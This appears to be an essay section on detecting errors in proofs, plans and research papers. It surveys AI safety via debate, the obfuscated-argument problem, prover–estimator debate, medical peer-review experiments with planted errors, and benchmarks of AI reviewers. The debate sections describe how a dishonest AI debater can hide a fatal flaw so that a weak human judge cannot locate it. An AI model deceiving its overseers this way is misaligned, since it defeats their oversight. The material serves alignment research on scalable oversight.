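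An ordinary proof doesn't have this property. If one line in a thousand is invalid, a checker who reads a random line has a one in a thousand chance of finding it. The rewriting has to spread the effects of an error across the whole text, and a simple code shows how. For every possible selection of positions in a string of bits, the code records whether the selected bits contain an odd or an even number of ones. If two strings differ in at least one bit, their records differ in exactly half the entries, so a single random entry has a 50% chance of telling them apart.

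This code turns twenty bits into a record of more than a million entries. Proofs of the PCP theorem use more compact codes, and in the best constructions the rewritten proof is longer than the original by a factor that grows only slowly with the original's length.

The writer needs a complete formal proof to start from, so somebody must already have stated all the premises. The checker must read the whole statement being proved, and the writer must finalize the text before learning which bits the checker will read. A text that differs from a good proof by a few misprints will usually pass, which does no harm. But a checker who rejects the text can tell the charity only that its proof is bad, not which line to fix, because the bits that failed may depend on many parts of the original proof.

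### Settling an argument at one disputed step

Most arguments aren't formal proofs, and nobody can rewrite them this way. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems argue for competing answers in front of a human judge, who may be much less capable than either. This depends on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

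Their main illustration is counting primes, the numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves. Suppose one system, Alice, says that there are 173 primes below 1,024. There are 172, but the judge can't count that far. Alice must also say how many primes are in each half of the range. The true counts are 97 below 512 and 75 from 512 up, so if her two counts add up to 173, at least one of them is wrong. The other system, Bob, points to a half whose count is wrong, and Alice has to split that half again. After ten rounds, they disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to check some addition and test that number, and doubling the range would add just one round.

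Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the debaters play perfectly and the number of steps grows only polynomially with the length of the question, a judge with modest computing power can settle any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, though it may need an enormous amount of time. A judge who hears only one side can settle the problems in NP, whose "yes" answers have short proofs that are easy to check. Irving and colleagues present these results as analogies, since human judges are not algorithms.

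Another of their examples is closer to reviewing a plan. Alice and Bob are asked where to go on holiday, and Alice suggests Alaska while Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the express service takes only two weeks. Alice has found what looks like an infeasible dependency, and the judge can settle the matter even if passports hadn't occurred to them. Debate could also help test the premise that no better use of the charity's money exists, because Bob has a reason to look for a counterexample. But if Bob doesn't know that the pupils are absent, he may never mention it.

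The judge also needs some ability. In a small experiment in *AI safety via debate*, the judge was a program that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. With six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent. Later tests with language models were less encouraging. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites Irving and Askell's suggestion that debate helps only judges above some minimum capability, and reports mixed results for weak judges. When the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate did not do significantly better than asking the judge directly.

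### When nobody can find the false step

Bob could always point to the half with the lie because Irving and colleagues put no limit on his computing power. Barnes and Christiano tried debates between people in *Debate update* and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated argument problem.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is extremely hard to factor. Fast tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors, so both debaters can know that RSA-2048 has smaller prime factors. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but if he could reliably say which, he could factor the number.

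This is a local error if we judge by location alone. One claim is false, and anyone who had the factor could show it with a single division. But two very capable debaters can't find the error, even though both know it exists.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because the honest debater might convince the judge that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. They were more worried by their debates about physics problems. In those debates, the dishonest debater would pick a related claim that is probably true if his answer is right and has about a 50 percent chance of being true if his answer is wrong. He would then argue for that claim in the same way, by picking another related claim, and so on. In the end he is either defending something true or has so many false assumptions to draw on that he can easily defend a false answer.

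The honest arguments looked much the same to the judge. Some had already reached around 30 steps when the debaters had laid out less than half of the argument, and the judge would often have needed to be at least 99 percent sure of a step to favour the honest side. Barnes and Christiano concluded that one can trust a large argument only if checking its steps at random would be enough to find a flaw, either because the argument is short enough or because overturning it would take many flaws.

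The PCP theorem applies to this kind of error because it lets a checker detect a false statement without finding the bad step. But the dishonest debater would first have to write out his whole argument, which would take impractically long for RSA-2048. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates that an honest debater can win in a manageable number of steps, even against an opponent who uses exponentially more. However, the debaters must write out in full an argument that a person could judge. For software, that would mean documentation explaining why every part of the code works.

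### Prover–estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the short debate and makes Bob's job easier. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability of each. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat these steps on the chosen subclaim, and so on, until a human judges the last one. Alice gains points only when she is right about the direction of Bob's error.

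Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each a 10 percent chance of being false. Alice will most likely pick a true one, so Bob's estimate will be off by only 0.1, and if she does the same in the next round, he will be off by about 0.01. Bob therefore doesn't have to find the flaw to ensure that Alice gains very little by hiding it.

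But Bob can also defeat a good argument by doubting each part slightly. An honest Alice therefore needs an argument that can survive small doubts, a condition that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a chance *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance *ρε* of changing. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so *ρ* = 4. The plan with twenty premises is much less stable, with *ρ* = 20, because in the worst case a 5 percent chance of error in each premise makes failure certain.

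With *d* rounds, prover–estimator debate needs on the order of *ρᵈ* debates before training gets a useful signal, compared with about *qᵈ* if each round chose among *q* subclaims at random. In a chain where every link must hold, *ρ* equals *q*, so prover–estimator debate does not reduce the number of debates. It needs far fewer when the evidence overlaps, as it does in the drug example.

An honest Alice must also be able to answer every subclaim she uses. The computation Bob needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round, so each round can include only a few. The guarantees hold on average over many questions, not for each one, and they assume the human's answers are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error as an open problem. Bob's guarantee against a dishonest prover, however, does not depend on stability. When an argument is unstable, the debate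 errs towards rejecting it, even if it is correct.

In an earlier version of their own paper, an error in one definition made the main theorem fail. The definition of stability used conditional probabilities where it should have used the overall probability of each subclaim. Three of the six co-authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed the error. The acknowledgements thank Lean for not accepting Irving's incomplete understanding of earlier versions of the proof. For future debates, the paper suggests requiring Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and using prover–estimator debate for the fuzzier ones.

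### Writing a plan for a weak reviewer

Whether a flaw is local or global thus depends partly on how people write the work down. Suppose the charity's planners add two columns to their timetable, one for the date of each task and one for the date when everything it needs will be available. The line for the report now shows that it is scheduled two weeks before the exam results will be available, so even a reviewer who knows nothing about schools can see the problem. The plan is still infeasible, but its flaw, previously spread over the timetable and an exam calendar, is now a local error.

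The new columns are a weaker certificate than the distance labels. A ring fails the check whatever labels it is given, but the charity's plan can easily pass review with a false date in it. If the planners wrongly believe that the results come out a month earlier, every line of the timetable will look fine. Somebody still has to check the date with the exam board, just as the judge in the prime-counting debate still has to test the last number.

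A weak reviewer also depends on whoever supplies the certificate. Planners who think to look up the date will probably notice the problem themselves, while those who don't may leave the exams out of the column. An opponent in a debate can supply the missing information, but only if they know it or can find it out.

None of this helps if the charity asks the wrong question. Alice and Bob can honestly settle whether tutoring raises scores, and Lean can confirm every calculation, even if nobody mentions the attendance registers.

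## What human reviewers catch and miss

Most papers and plans reach reviewers as ordinary prose, with no certificate to check and no opponent to point out the weak step. In the 1990s, the editors of some medical journals began planting errors in papers to measure how well reviewers find them under these conditions.

### Planted errors in medical papers

Baxt and colleagues (*Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, 1998) invented a paper about a trial in which propranolol, a heart drug, appeared to relieve migraine, and sent it to every reviewer of the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Godlee (*Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, 1998) altered a paper that the *BMJ* had accepted but not yet printed. Schroter, Black and colleagues (*Effects of training on quality of peer review*, 2004) put errors into three published trials of ways to organise clinical work and sent all three, some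 months apart, to the same *BMJ* reviewers. Their second article, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), describes which errors the reviewers found.

| Test paper | Reviewers | Planted errors | Average share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented migraine trial | 203 | 10 major, 13 minor | About 34% of the major, 23% of the minor |
| Altered *BMJ* paper | 221 | 8 | About 25% |
| Three altered trials | 607 | 9 major, 5 minor in each | 29%, 30% and 33% of the major |

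Individual reviewers varied widely around these averages. Martyn, who helped run the Godlee experiment, describes its results in *Peer review* (2011), an imaginary conversation between Socrates and a journal editor. A few reviewers commented on four or five of the eight errors, more commented on one or two, and "quite a lot" commented on none.

Godlee mainly tested whether reviewers do better when they don't know who wrote the paper or when they have to sign their reports. Neither made any difference. One group didn't know it was in an experiment, and it did no better or worse than the others, which is some reason to think the artificial setting didn't distort the results much.

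### Lists of errors and verdicts

Detection rates include only the errors that reviewers reported, and reviewers may have noticed more. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, recalled in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that she had reviewed a *BMJ* paper with eight planted errors, apparently the one used in Godlee's study. She listed three fatal flaws, offered to look for more if the editors wanted them, and never heard back. She suspected that many other reviewers had also decided to "fire a quick paragraph to hole the paper below the waterline" and gone back to work. Schroter and colleagues also acknowledge that some reviewers may have stopped once they had found enough to justify rejecting a paper.

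This can't be the whole explanation, because reviewers who liked the paper had no such reason to stop. In Baxt's experiment, those who recommended rejection reported 39 percent of the major errors, while the few who recommended acceptance reported only 17 percent. Schroter and colleagues also found that reviewers who did not reject the papers detected fewer errors.

Reviewers were better at deciding whether to reject a paper than at finding its errors. On the second of the three altered trials, untrained reviewers found an average of 2.13 of the nine major errors, yet 76 percent correctly recommended rejection. A reviewer needs to find only one fatal flaw to reject a paper. If she has an independent 30 percent chance of noticing each of nine flaws, she will notice at least one 96 percent of the time. With three flaws that falls to 66 percent, and with one it is 30 percent. Schroter and colleagues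 say that *BMJ* reviewers would not normally receive papers as bad as the test papers, so these experiments probably overstate how often reviewers reach the right verdict in practice.

### Design flaws and reporting errors

In all three of Schroter's papers, reviewers caught biased randomisation more often than any other error. Something other than chance decided who got the treatment, much like comparing pupils who attend tutoring with pupils who don't. This error has global consequences because it can invalidate the whole result. Over 60 percent of the reviewers who rejected a paper reported the bias, compared with fewer than 40 percent of those who did not reject.

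In another test, readers caught a much smaller share of errors that anyone could show by comparing two passages. According to an editorial summarised in the NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review*, 260 readers of a clinical trial report missed 95 percent of its 39 discrepancies. The figure isn't directly comparable with Schroter's, because the readers included students as well as doctors and scientists, and 39 discrepancies is a lot to find. Reviewers also miss reporting failures, where a paper leaves out something that readers need to know. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of these deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

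Reviewers seem to have caught a serious design flaw more often than small reporting errors. We would expect the opposite if local errors were always easier to catch. I think the most likely reason is familiarity.

Anyone who has learned to read clinical trials asks early on how the patients were allocated, and the answer is usually in one paragraph of the methods. Few people read a paper to check whether its numbers agree with each other.

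Reviewers were poor at spotting less familiar global flaws. Schroter and colleagues warn editors in particular about errors concerning a study's context, which reviewers tended to miss. In Baxt's experiment, 68 percent of the reviewers failed to realise that the paper's results did not support its conclusions.

Arthur's *Assessment of Errors in Peer Reviews Published With Articles in The BMJ* examined 12 articles from July 2021 and the reports of their 45 reviewers. It rated each review process from 1 to 5 on how well it handled two kinds of error. "Study errors" are the ones that statisticians and epidemiologists look for. "Mental model errors" lie in the beliefs behind a study, such as a mistaken diagnostic category or a wrong idea of how a treatment works, and are similar to faulty framing assumptions in a plan. The median score was 4.5 for study errors and 2 for mental model errors.

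This evidence supports the same conclusion as Schroter's, but only weakly, because Arthur worked alone and nobody had planted any errors. Reviewers had to actively criticise the underlying model to get a high score, so a low score may mean that they overlooked a bad assumption or that there was little wrong to find.

### What training changed

Schroter and colleagues gave one group of reviewers a full day of teaching, mailed a second group a self-taught package, and gave a third no training. Two to three months later, the package group found an average of 3.14 of the nine major errors, the course group 2.96, and the untrained group 2.13. The trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection. But on a five-point scale of review quality, neither trained group gained the 0.4 points that the researchers had decided in advance would matter to an editor.

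About six months after the training, the trained and untrained groups no longer differed significantly in the number of errors they found. The trained groups found slightly more errors than before (averaging 3.37 and 3.18), so they don't seem to have forgotten what they learned, but the untrained group improved more, to 2.71. Two rounds of practice may have taught the untrained reviewers some of the same things as the training. The third paper may also have been easier, and weaker reviewers had been more likely to drop out.

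Later reviews of the evidence are no more encouraging. Cochrane, which compiles systematic reviews of medical research, examined ten studies and concluded that training may help reviewers detect slightly more errors. Emails reminding reviewers to use a reporting checklist probably did little or nothing to make papers more complete.

### What code review finds

Programmers usually review each other's changes before adding them to a product, and most would say they do it to find defects. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified what reviewers found in industrial and student projects. About 75 percent of the defects made the code harder to understand or change without affecting what the software visibly did.

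Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, compared what people at Microsoft wanted from code review with what they got. Finding defects was the leading motive, but of the 570 review comments they classified, only about 14 percent were about defects, and many of those were about small logic errors. Comments suggesting improvements to working code were about twice as common as comments about defects. Reviewers struggled most to understand what a change was for, and those who already knew the code gave more useful comments.

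A small study in the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997) suggests a similar pattern in medical editing. Purcell and Davidoff traced 206 changes made to seven papers between submission and publication. Nearly half added missing information, about 30 percent removed surplus information, and only 2.9 percent corrected what they call structural errors.

None of these three studies gives a detection rate, because nobody knew how many flaws there were to find. Reviewers may comment little on design because they miss its flaws or because the design is mostly sound. There is also less point in objecting to the design once the code is finished, since changing it would mean throwing work away.

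### Reviewing the plan before the work

Some journals try to avoid this waste with registered reports. Reviewers judge the question and the methods before the researchers collect any data, and the journal commits to publishing the results however they turn out. A reviewer of the tutoring study could then persuade the charity to assign places by lottery, which is impossible once the study is finished.

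Soderberg and colleagues (2021), in *Initial Evidence of Research Quality of Registered Reports Compared with the Standard Publishing Model*, asked 353 researchers to rate 29 registered reports and 57 comparable ordinary papers. On a difference scale from −4 to +4, registered reports scored 0.99 higher for the rigour of their methods but only 0.13 higher for novelty, a difference that was not statistically significant. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, found that 44 percent of registered reports in psychology supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96 percent of ordinary papers.

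The second result suggests that registered reports reduce the pressure to find something positive, which is valuable but has little to do with whether reviewers catch flaws in a plan. The ratings are more relevant, but researchers chose the format themselves, and careful researchers may be more likely to choose it. Neither study counted the flaws that reviewers caught or missed in the plans.

A premortem is an easier way to review a plan. The team imagines that the plan has already failed, and each member writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein, who popularised the method, wrote in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) that this sort of imagined hindsight makes people 30 percent better at identifying the correct reasons for future outcomes. He cited *Back to the Future* (Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, 1989), which doesn't support so strong a claim. The researchers asked people to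 explain events, then counted and classified their reasons without testing whether they were correct. People gave more reasons when they took the event as certain, and placing it in the past or the future made little difference.

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence*, gave 178 people a plan for handling a flu epidemic at a university. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who criticised it in other ways, such as listing its pros and cons. Losing confidence is an improvement only if they had been too confident, and the experiment didn't establish how good the plan was. A premortem might well bring up the late exam results if somebody on the team knows the date and had felt awkward about mentioning it.

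### Expertise, time and the question

A reviewer can miss a flaw because she knows too little, because she spends too little time on the review, or because nobody asked her to look for it. The experiments on planted errors mostly can't separate these causes, but other studies give some evidence about each.

Of the things that might improve review, expertise has the best evidence. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* describes a randomised trial in which adding a methods expert to the reviewers improved the final papers, but suggesting that reviewers use a checklist had no significant effect. It is harder to say who counts as an expert. In one of the studies at the Peer Review Congress, reviewers trained in epidemiology or statistics wrote somewhat better reviews. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer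 Reviewers*, found no such effect in 2,856 reviews, and academic rank didn't predict quality either. Both studies used ratings of the reviews instead of counting errors. The ratings do seem to partly reflect how many flaws reviewers catch, since Callaham had found earlier that highly rated reviewers reported twice as many flaws in a fictitious manuscript as poorly rated reviewers did.

None of these trials tested the effect of giving reviewers more or less time. According to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, reviewers in Schroter's trial spent a little under two hours on a paper, and training made little difference to how long they took. They spent less time on the third paper than on the first two but found slightly more errors in it, so hurry alone does not explain missed errors. Still, even an expert cannot compare every number in a trial report with every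 other in two hours.

Editors often didn't ask reviewers about the things they said they cared about. In a survey of clinical journals at the same congress, 97 percent of editors said that criteria such as the validity of the data decided whether they accepted a paper. Only 33 percent of the journals' review forms covered important aspects of study design, and 7 percent covered the assessment of measurements. Adding a question to the form may not be enough, since checklists had disappointing results, though the checklists in these trials mainly concerned what a paper should report.

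More time would help the charity's reviewer catch the wrong total, and a course in study design would help her catch the problem with the comparison group, but neither would prompt her to ask whether tutoring is the right thing to study. In the planted-error experiments, human reviewers caught roughly a quarter to a third of serious errors. This is a baseline for judging AI reviewers, but the errors were in medical papers and were mostly of kinds that a methods course covers. There is no comparable figure for how often people notice that a plan addresses the wrong problem.

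## AI reviewers tested with errors planted in papers

Researchers test AI reviewers by planting errors in papers, much as the medical editors tested human reviewers. A language model can review a paper in a minute or two, so researchers can test a dozen reviewers on the same errors and have each one read the paper both with and without the planted errors.

### How such a test is built

Tests with planted errors need papers that have few errors of their own, because an AI reviewer may report a serious mistake that was already there and get no credit for it. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses papers from ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, because experts had already reviewed them. The papers should also be newer than the models' training data, since a model trained on the original could flag an altered sentence from memory.

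Another language model then usually makes the edit. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, used a program that accepted an edit only if the original wording occurred exactly once in the paper's source file, the citation labels stayed the same, and the edited paper could still be typeset. A reader must also be able to find the error, so Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, left the contradicting evidence in place. In one example, the edit changes a speed-up of 2.25 times to 2.5, but the results section still reports 2.25.

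Reviews are prose, so someone has to decide whether a complaint refers to the planted error. Zubeldia and colleagues had three language models from different companies decide this by majority vote. One of the researchers checked 132 of the decisions, all about a single paper, without seeing the models' answers, and agreed with 127. In the other five, the models had counted a detection that the researcher rejected, so the published detection rates may be slightly too high.

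False positives are harder to count. Researchers usually give the reviewer a clean copy of the paper, and judges must decide without an answer key whether each complaint is false or about a real flaw in the original. In the Zubeldia audit, the judges' verdicts correlated at 0.90 or more when they matched reviews to planted errors, but only at 0.32 to 0.58 when they decided whether general complaints about clean copies were false.

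### An audit with 357 errors

Zubeldia and colleagues used 15 astrophysics papers from one day in April 2026 and 15 machine-learning papers from one day in July, none longer than 20 pages. They made three faulty copies of each paper and kept a clean one. Each faulty copy had a misreported citation, a wrong number, a mathematical error and a "general issue", which could be anything from a typo to a contradiction between sections. Each kind of error was subtle in one copy, clear in another and blatant in the third. One paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors, so there were 357 errors instead of 360.

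One subtle planted error changed a table entry from 47,279 to 47,269. A clear one changed a paper's new running time from 4 minutes to 6 but kept the claim of a 200-fold speed-up, although going from 13 hours to 6 minutes is only a 130-fold speed-up. A blatant one split a set of models into 40 percent and 75 percent, which add up to 115 percent.

Nine of the twelve reviewer systems in the audit used large commercial models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each reviewed the papers under two prompts, one a single-sentence request for a referee report and the other almost 6,000 words of instructions. Claude Code, a program that lets Claude open files and run code, used the same two prompts. The ninth system was Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves. It combines models from all three companies and has separate modules for checking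 citations, mathematics and numbers. The remaining three systems were publicly available reviewers.

The table gives the percentage of planted errors that each main system found. The first figure is for astrophysics and the second for machine learning. All used the long instructions except Skepthical, which used its own pipeline.

| System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
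| GPT-5.5 | 18 / 58 | 80 / 91 | 76 / 91 | 73 / 84 | 61 / 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21 / 58 | 79 / 84 | 55 / 78 | 58 / 69 | 53 / 72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 / 27 | 58 / 58 | 45 / 62 | 36 / 58 | 37 / 51 |
| Claude Code | 27 / 60 | 91 / 87 | 71 / 71 | 56 / 76 | 61 / 73 |
| Skepthical | 47 / 53 | 80 / 91 | 74 / 78 | 82 / 84 | 71 / 77 |

Two of the public reviewers, small models trained on machine-learning papers and reviews, found less than 3 percent of the errors, even in machine learning. The third, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, was tested only in astrophysics, where it found 41 percent. GPT-5.5 came within two points of Skepthical in both fields when given a shorter set of instructions, which makes Skepthical's lead in astrophysics less impressive.

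The best of these rates are far higher than in the medical experiments, where human reviewers found a quarter to a third of the errors. But the papers and errors were different, and no people reviewed these 30 papers for comparison.

Wrong numbers were among the easiest errors for the AI systems to find, although many can be noticed only by comparing the abstract with a table several pages later. Human readers did badly at such comparisons in the clinical trial report with 39 discrepancies.

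Among the general issues, the subtle errors were slips such as "affect" for "effect", the clear ones included conflicts between methods and results and mentions of evidence missing from the paper, and the blatant ones included an abstract that contradicts the rest of the paper. In machine learning, the systems found 71 percent of the subtle errors, 45 percent of the clear ones and 81 percent of the blatant ones, averaged over all but the two small models. A conflict between distant passages can therefore be harder or easier to find than a misspelled word, depending on how stark the conflict is.

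Excluding the two small models, the judges rated fewer than 9 percent of each system's complaints about the clean astrophysics papers as clearly false. But they rejected 30 percent of the complaints about mathematics in astrophysics and 67 percent in machine learning, compared with 3 percent of the general complaints.

### Why misreported citations were hard to find

A misreported citation is about as local as an error can be, since one sentence disagrees with its source. Yet in astrophysics, citation errors were the hardest kind for almost every system to detect. GPT-5.5 with the long instructions found 18 percent of them and more than 70 percent of every other kind of error.

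A planted error can be hard to find because the altered sentence still looks fine. One paper adopted an earlier estimate that 14.3 percent of a group of stars have a "cold Jupiter", a giant planet far from its star, and the edit changed this to 16.5 percent. Nobody could notice the change by reading the paper more carefully. Of the three properties of a flaw, the location is a single number, the consequence may be small, and the knowledge needed to find the error is in another document.

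Skepthical selects up to ten of a paper's most important claims about other work, downloads the papers they cite, and has a model compare each claim with its source. It then selects up to three more claims that look suspicious. In astrophysics, it found 47 percent of the citation errors, while none of the other eleven systems found more than 27 percent. Giving a reviewer access to the sources made little difference unless something forced it to use them. Claude Code, for example, could have downloaded the same papers, but its logs contain no such downloads.

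Skepthical still missed more than half of the citation errors, mostly because it had not picked the altered claim for checking. Comparing one claim with one source is a local task, like checking a premise. Choosing ten claims from a whole paper is more like thinking of the premise in the first place, because it requires judging which claims matter or look odd.

In machine learning, Skepthical's advantage disappeared. The three models with the long instructions and no access to the sources found 47 percent of the citation errors between them on average, up from 17 percent in astrophysics. Zubeldia and colleagues give two reasons. First, 14 of the 45 citation errors in machine learning were ones that a person who knew the field could reject from memory, such as credit for a famous method going to the wrong paper. In astrophysics there were only 4. But with the same mix of errors as in astrophysics,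 the models would still have found about 40 percent, so this explains only about a quarter of the gain. The rest probably comes from the models knowing the machine-learning literature better. (Claude sorted the errors into these groups in a single pass, so the split is rough.)

Reviewers of the charity's plan would differ in the same way. One who happened to know the earlier tutoring study would see at once that ten points should be five, while an equally careful reviewer who didn't know the study would have to look it up.

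### Errors in the argument

Many of the errors in the Zubeldia audit do little damage to a paper's argument. *SciReview*, a benchmark presented at ICML in 2026, uses conceptual errors that are plausible in context but have serious consequences. Experts planted them in research texts that they or other experts had written, and explained why each one was wrong. They excluded edits that would make the text incoherent and mistakes that a reader could find by looking something up. They also tested the errors on several leading models to set the difficulty, so the detection rates partly reflect the difficulty they chose.

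GPT-5.4 had the highest detection rate, averaging 62 percent. Under a stricter rule that disqualified any run with a false positive, its score fell to 10 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro retained 45 percent, and experts rated its reviews the best overall. If GPT-5.4 found errors about equally often in runs with and without false positives, roughly five in six of its runs contained at least one false positive.

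The strict rule is harsh, because one mistaken objection hardly makes a review worthless. How much a false positive matters depends on how much work it takes to check. The charity can dismiss a mistaken complaint about a sum within seconds, but it might spend a week collecting last year's scores to check a mistaken claim that the two groups of pupils aren't comparable.

An older test, *FLAWS*, has 713 paper-error pairs, in which each planted error invalidates one of the paper's main claims. The models had to rank the passages most likely to contain the error. GPT-5, the best of five models in 2025, had the right passage among its first three guesses 19.2 percent of the time and among its first ten 39.1 percent. Newer models may do much better, but these models were explicitly told to look for the errors, so an error can evidently invalidate a main claim and still be hard to find.

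Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, measured how bad reasoning in a paper affects the whole review. They treat a paper as a hierarchy in which the method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions support the main findings. A language model maps this hierarchy and breaks one of the links. It might present a correlation as a cause, or add a claim of an "even greater improvement" of 7 percent that no experiment showed. It might also lower a score in the results from 0.907 to 0.807, so that the conclusion no longer follows. The model then carries the change through the rest of the text.

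For comparison, Dycke and Gurevych also made harmless edits, such as switching between American and British spelling. They expected reviews of the broken papers to be more negative, comment more on the soundness of the research and give lower scores, but they found no significant effect.

The reviewers may still have noticed some of the flaws. Dycke and Gurevych compared overall features of the reviews and didn't check whether each review mentioned the planted error, so the average could have hidden a few detections. Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) did check for mentions in *ProReviewer*, using 115 papers from the same collection. Their system keeps a log of the paper's claims, open questions and findings, and uses it to decide which section to read next. It reported 27 percent of the planted errors. The best competing system reported 21 percent, although it ran on a model with about 50 times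 as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

Fang and colleagues also found cases where the system recorded the error in its log but left it out of the review. Greenhalgh deliberately did something similar when she stopped after three fatal flaws. All the systems in this retest ran on open-weight models, so the retest doesn't show how the leading commercial models would do on the same papers.

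### Errors that span several sections

*PaperAudit-Bench* (Tu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of errors by location. They planted errors of eight types in 220 conference papers, more than ten in each, and marked the ones that a reader can find only by comparing sections.

Cross-section errors did not have clearly lower detection rates than errors overall, which suggests that location does not decide how hard an error is to find. When GPT-5 read the whole paper at once, it found 68 percent of all errors and 64 percent of the cross-section ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 54 and 50 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, tested on a different set of planted errors, found 35 percent of all errors and 54 percent of the cross-section ones.

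Access to the rest of the paper did matter. In another version of the test, the models read one section at a time, along with a shared summary of the whole paper. Without the summary, they found 3 to 5 percentage points fewer errors overall and 5 to 10 points fewer cross-section errors. This fits the earlier suspicion that a global flaw can be hard to find simply because the reviewer sees too little of the material.

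The type of error made a larger difference. When GPT-5 read by section with the summary, it found 83 percent of the errors in the logic of a method but only 54 percent of the distorted claims, which go beyond what a paper's results support. It also found 83 percent of the missing disclosures, such as a failure to report the computing power used. These are omissions, but conferences routinely ask for this information, and a reviewer with a standard list can notice when an item is missing.

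Detection rates also depend heavily on which model plants the errors. In another part of the same study, GPT-5 found 72 percent of the errors it had planted itself but only 41 percent of those planted by Grok 4, a model from xAI. The main reason seems to be that GPT-5 planted easier errors, not that models are better at spotting their own, since Gemini 2.5 Pro also found more of GPT-5's errors (58 percent) than of its own (39 percent). A detection rate is therefore very weak evidence of a reviewer's ability unless the errors are described.

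### Asking for a review or asking for errors

In 2023, Liu and Shah gave GPT-4 and other models 13 short papers, each with one deliberate error. According to Xi and colleagues, the models were poor at finding the errors when asked to review each paper as a whole, and did better when asked specifically to look for errors.

Telling AI reviewers what to check still helps them find planted errors. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 conference submissions and had two open-weight models review them. The models found 12.1 percent of the errors when simply asked for a review, and 22.2 percent when also told to check the abstract's numbers against the results and the text against the figures. Without that added instruction, they found none of the errors that reversed the direction of a trend. Both models were well behind the leading ones by 2026, and one of them also proposed the errors and judged the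 reviews, so the increase is more informative than either rate.

The Zubeldia audit tested the same thing with stronger models and a third prompt of 471 words, which only named the kinds of error to look for, with brief examples. The table shows the percentage of errors found in the astrophysics papers and, in brackets, the percentage of complaints about clean copies that were false.

| System | One-sentence request | Kinds of error named | Full instructions |
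|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5 (8.7) | 68.9 (17.1) | 61.3 (3.4) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7 (1.0) | 52.5 (19.3) | 53.3 (5.2) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9 (7.0) | 20.9 (27.3) | 37.3 (5.6) |
| Claude Code | 28.8 (7.4) | 53.1 (16.7) | 61.0 (3.5) |

Naming the kinds of error raised Claude's detection rate nearly as much as the full instructions did. It also produced many more false complaints, mostly about mathematics, and the full instructions removed most of these. On machine learning papers, the full instructions also raised GPT-5.5's detection rate, from 63.9 to 81.1 percent, but they didn't reduce its false complaints in the same way.

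How thoroughly Claude Code checked a paper depended on the request. Given a one-sentence request, it read the paper and replied without running any calculations, although it had the tools to do so. With the full instructions, it wrote and ran 21 programs to check the astrophysics papers. A low detection rate under a vague request is therefore weak evidence that a model can't find an error.

The instructions mostly help with errors that their writer thought of, and they may draw attention away from others. In astrophysics, the 471-word prompt greatly improved Gemini's detection of wrong numbers and mathematical errors, but detection of general issues fell from 27 to 11 percent for Gemini and from 44 to 33 percent for Claude Code. The samples are small, and in machine learning both rates for general issues rose. None of these tests planted the flaw of addressing the wrong problem, so they couldn't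 measure whether adding "ask whether this is the right problem" to a prompt helps.

### What a small edit can plant

To test reviewers, someone could plant errors in a corrected version of the charity's plan. Changing 480 to 440 would plant the wrong total. Moving the deadline forward by a month would plant the infeasible dependency. This also takes only one edit, but it would ruin the plan. Deleting the sentence about drawing lots for places and adjusting the analysis to match would plant the unfair comparison, which is also a global flaw.

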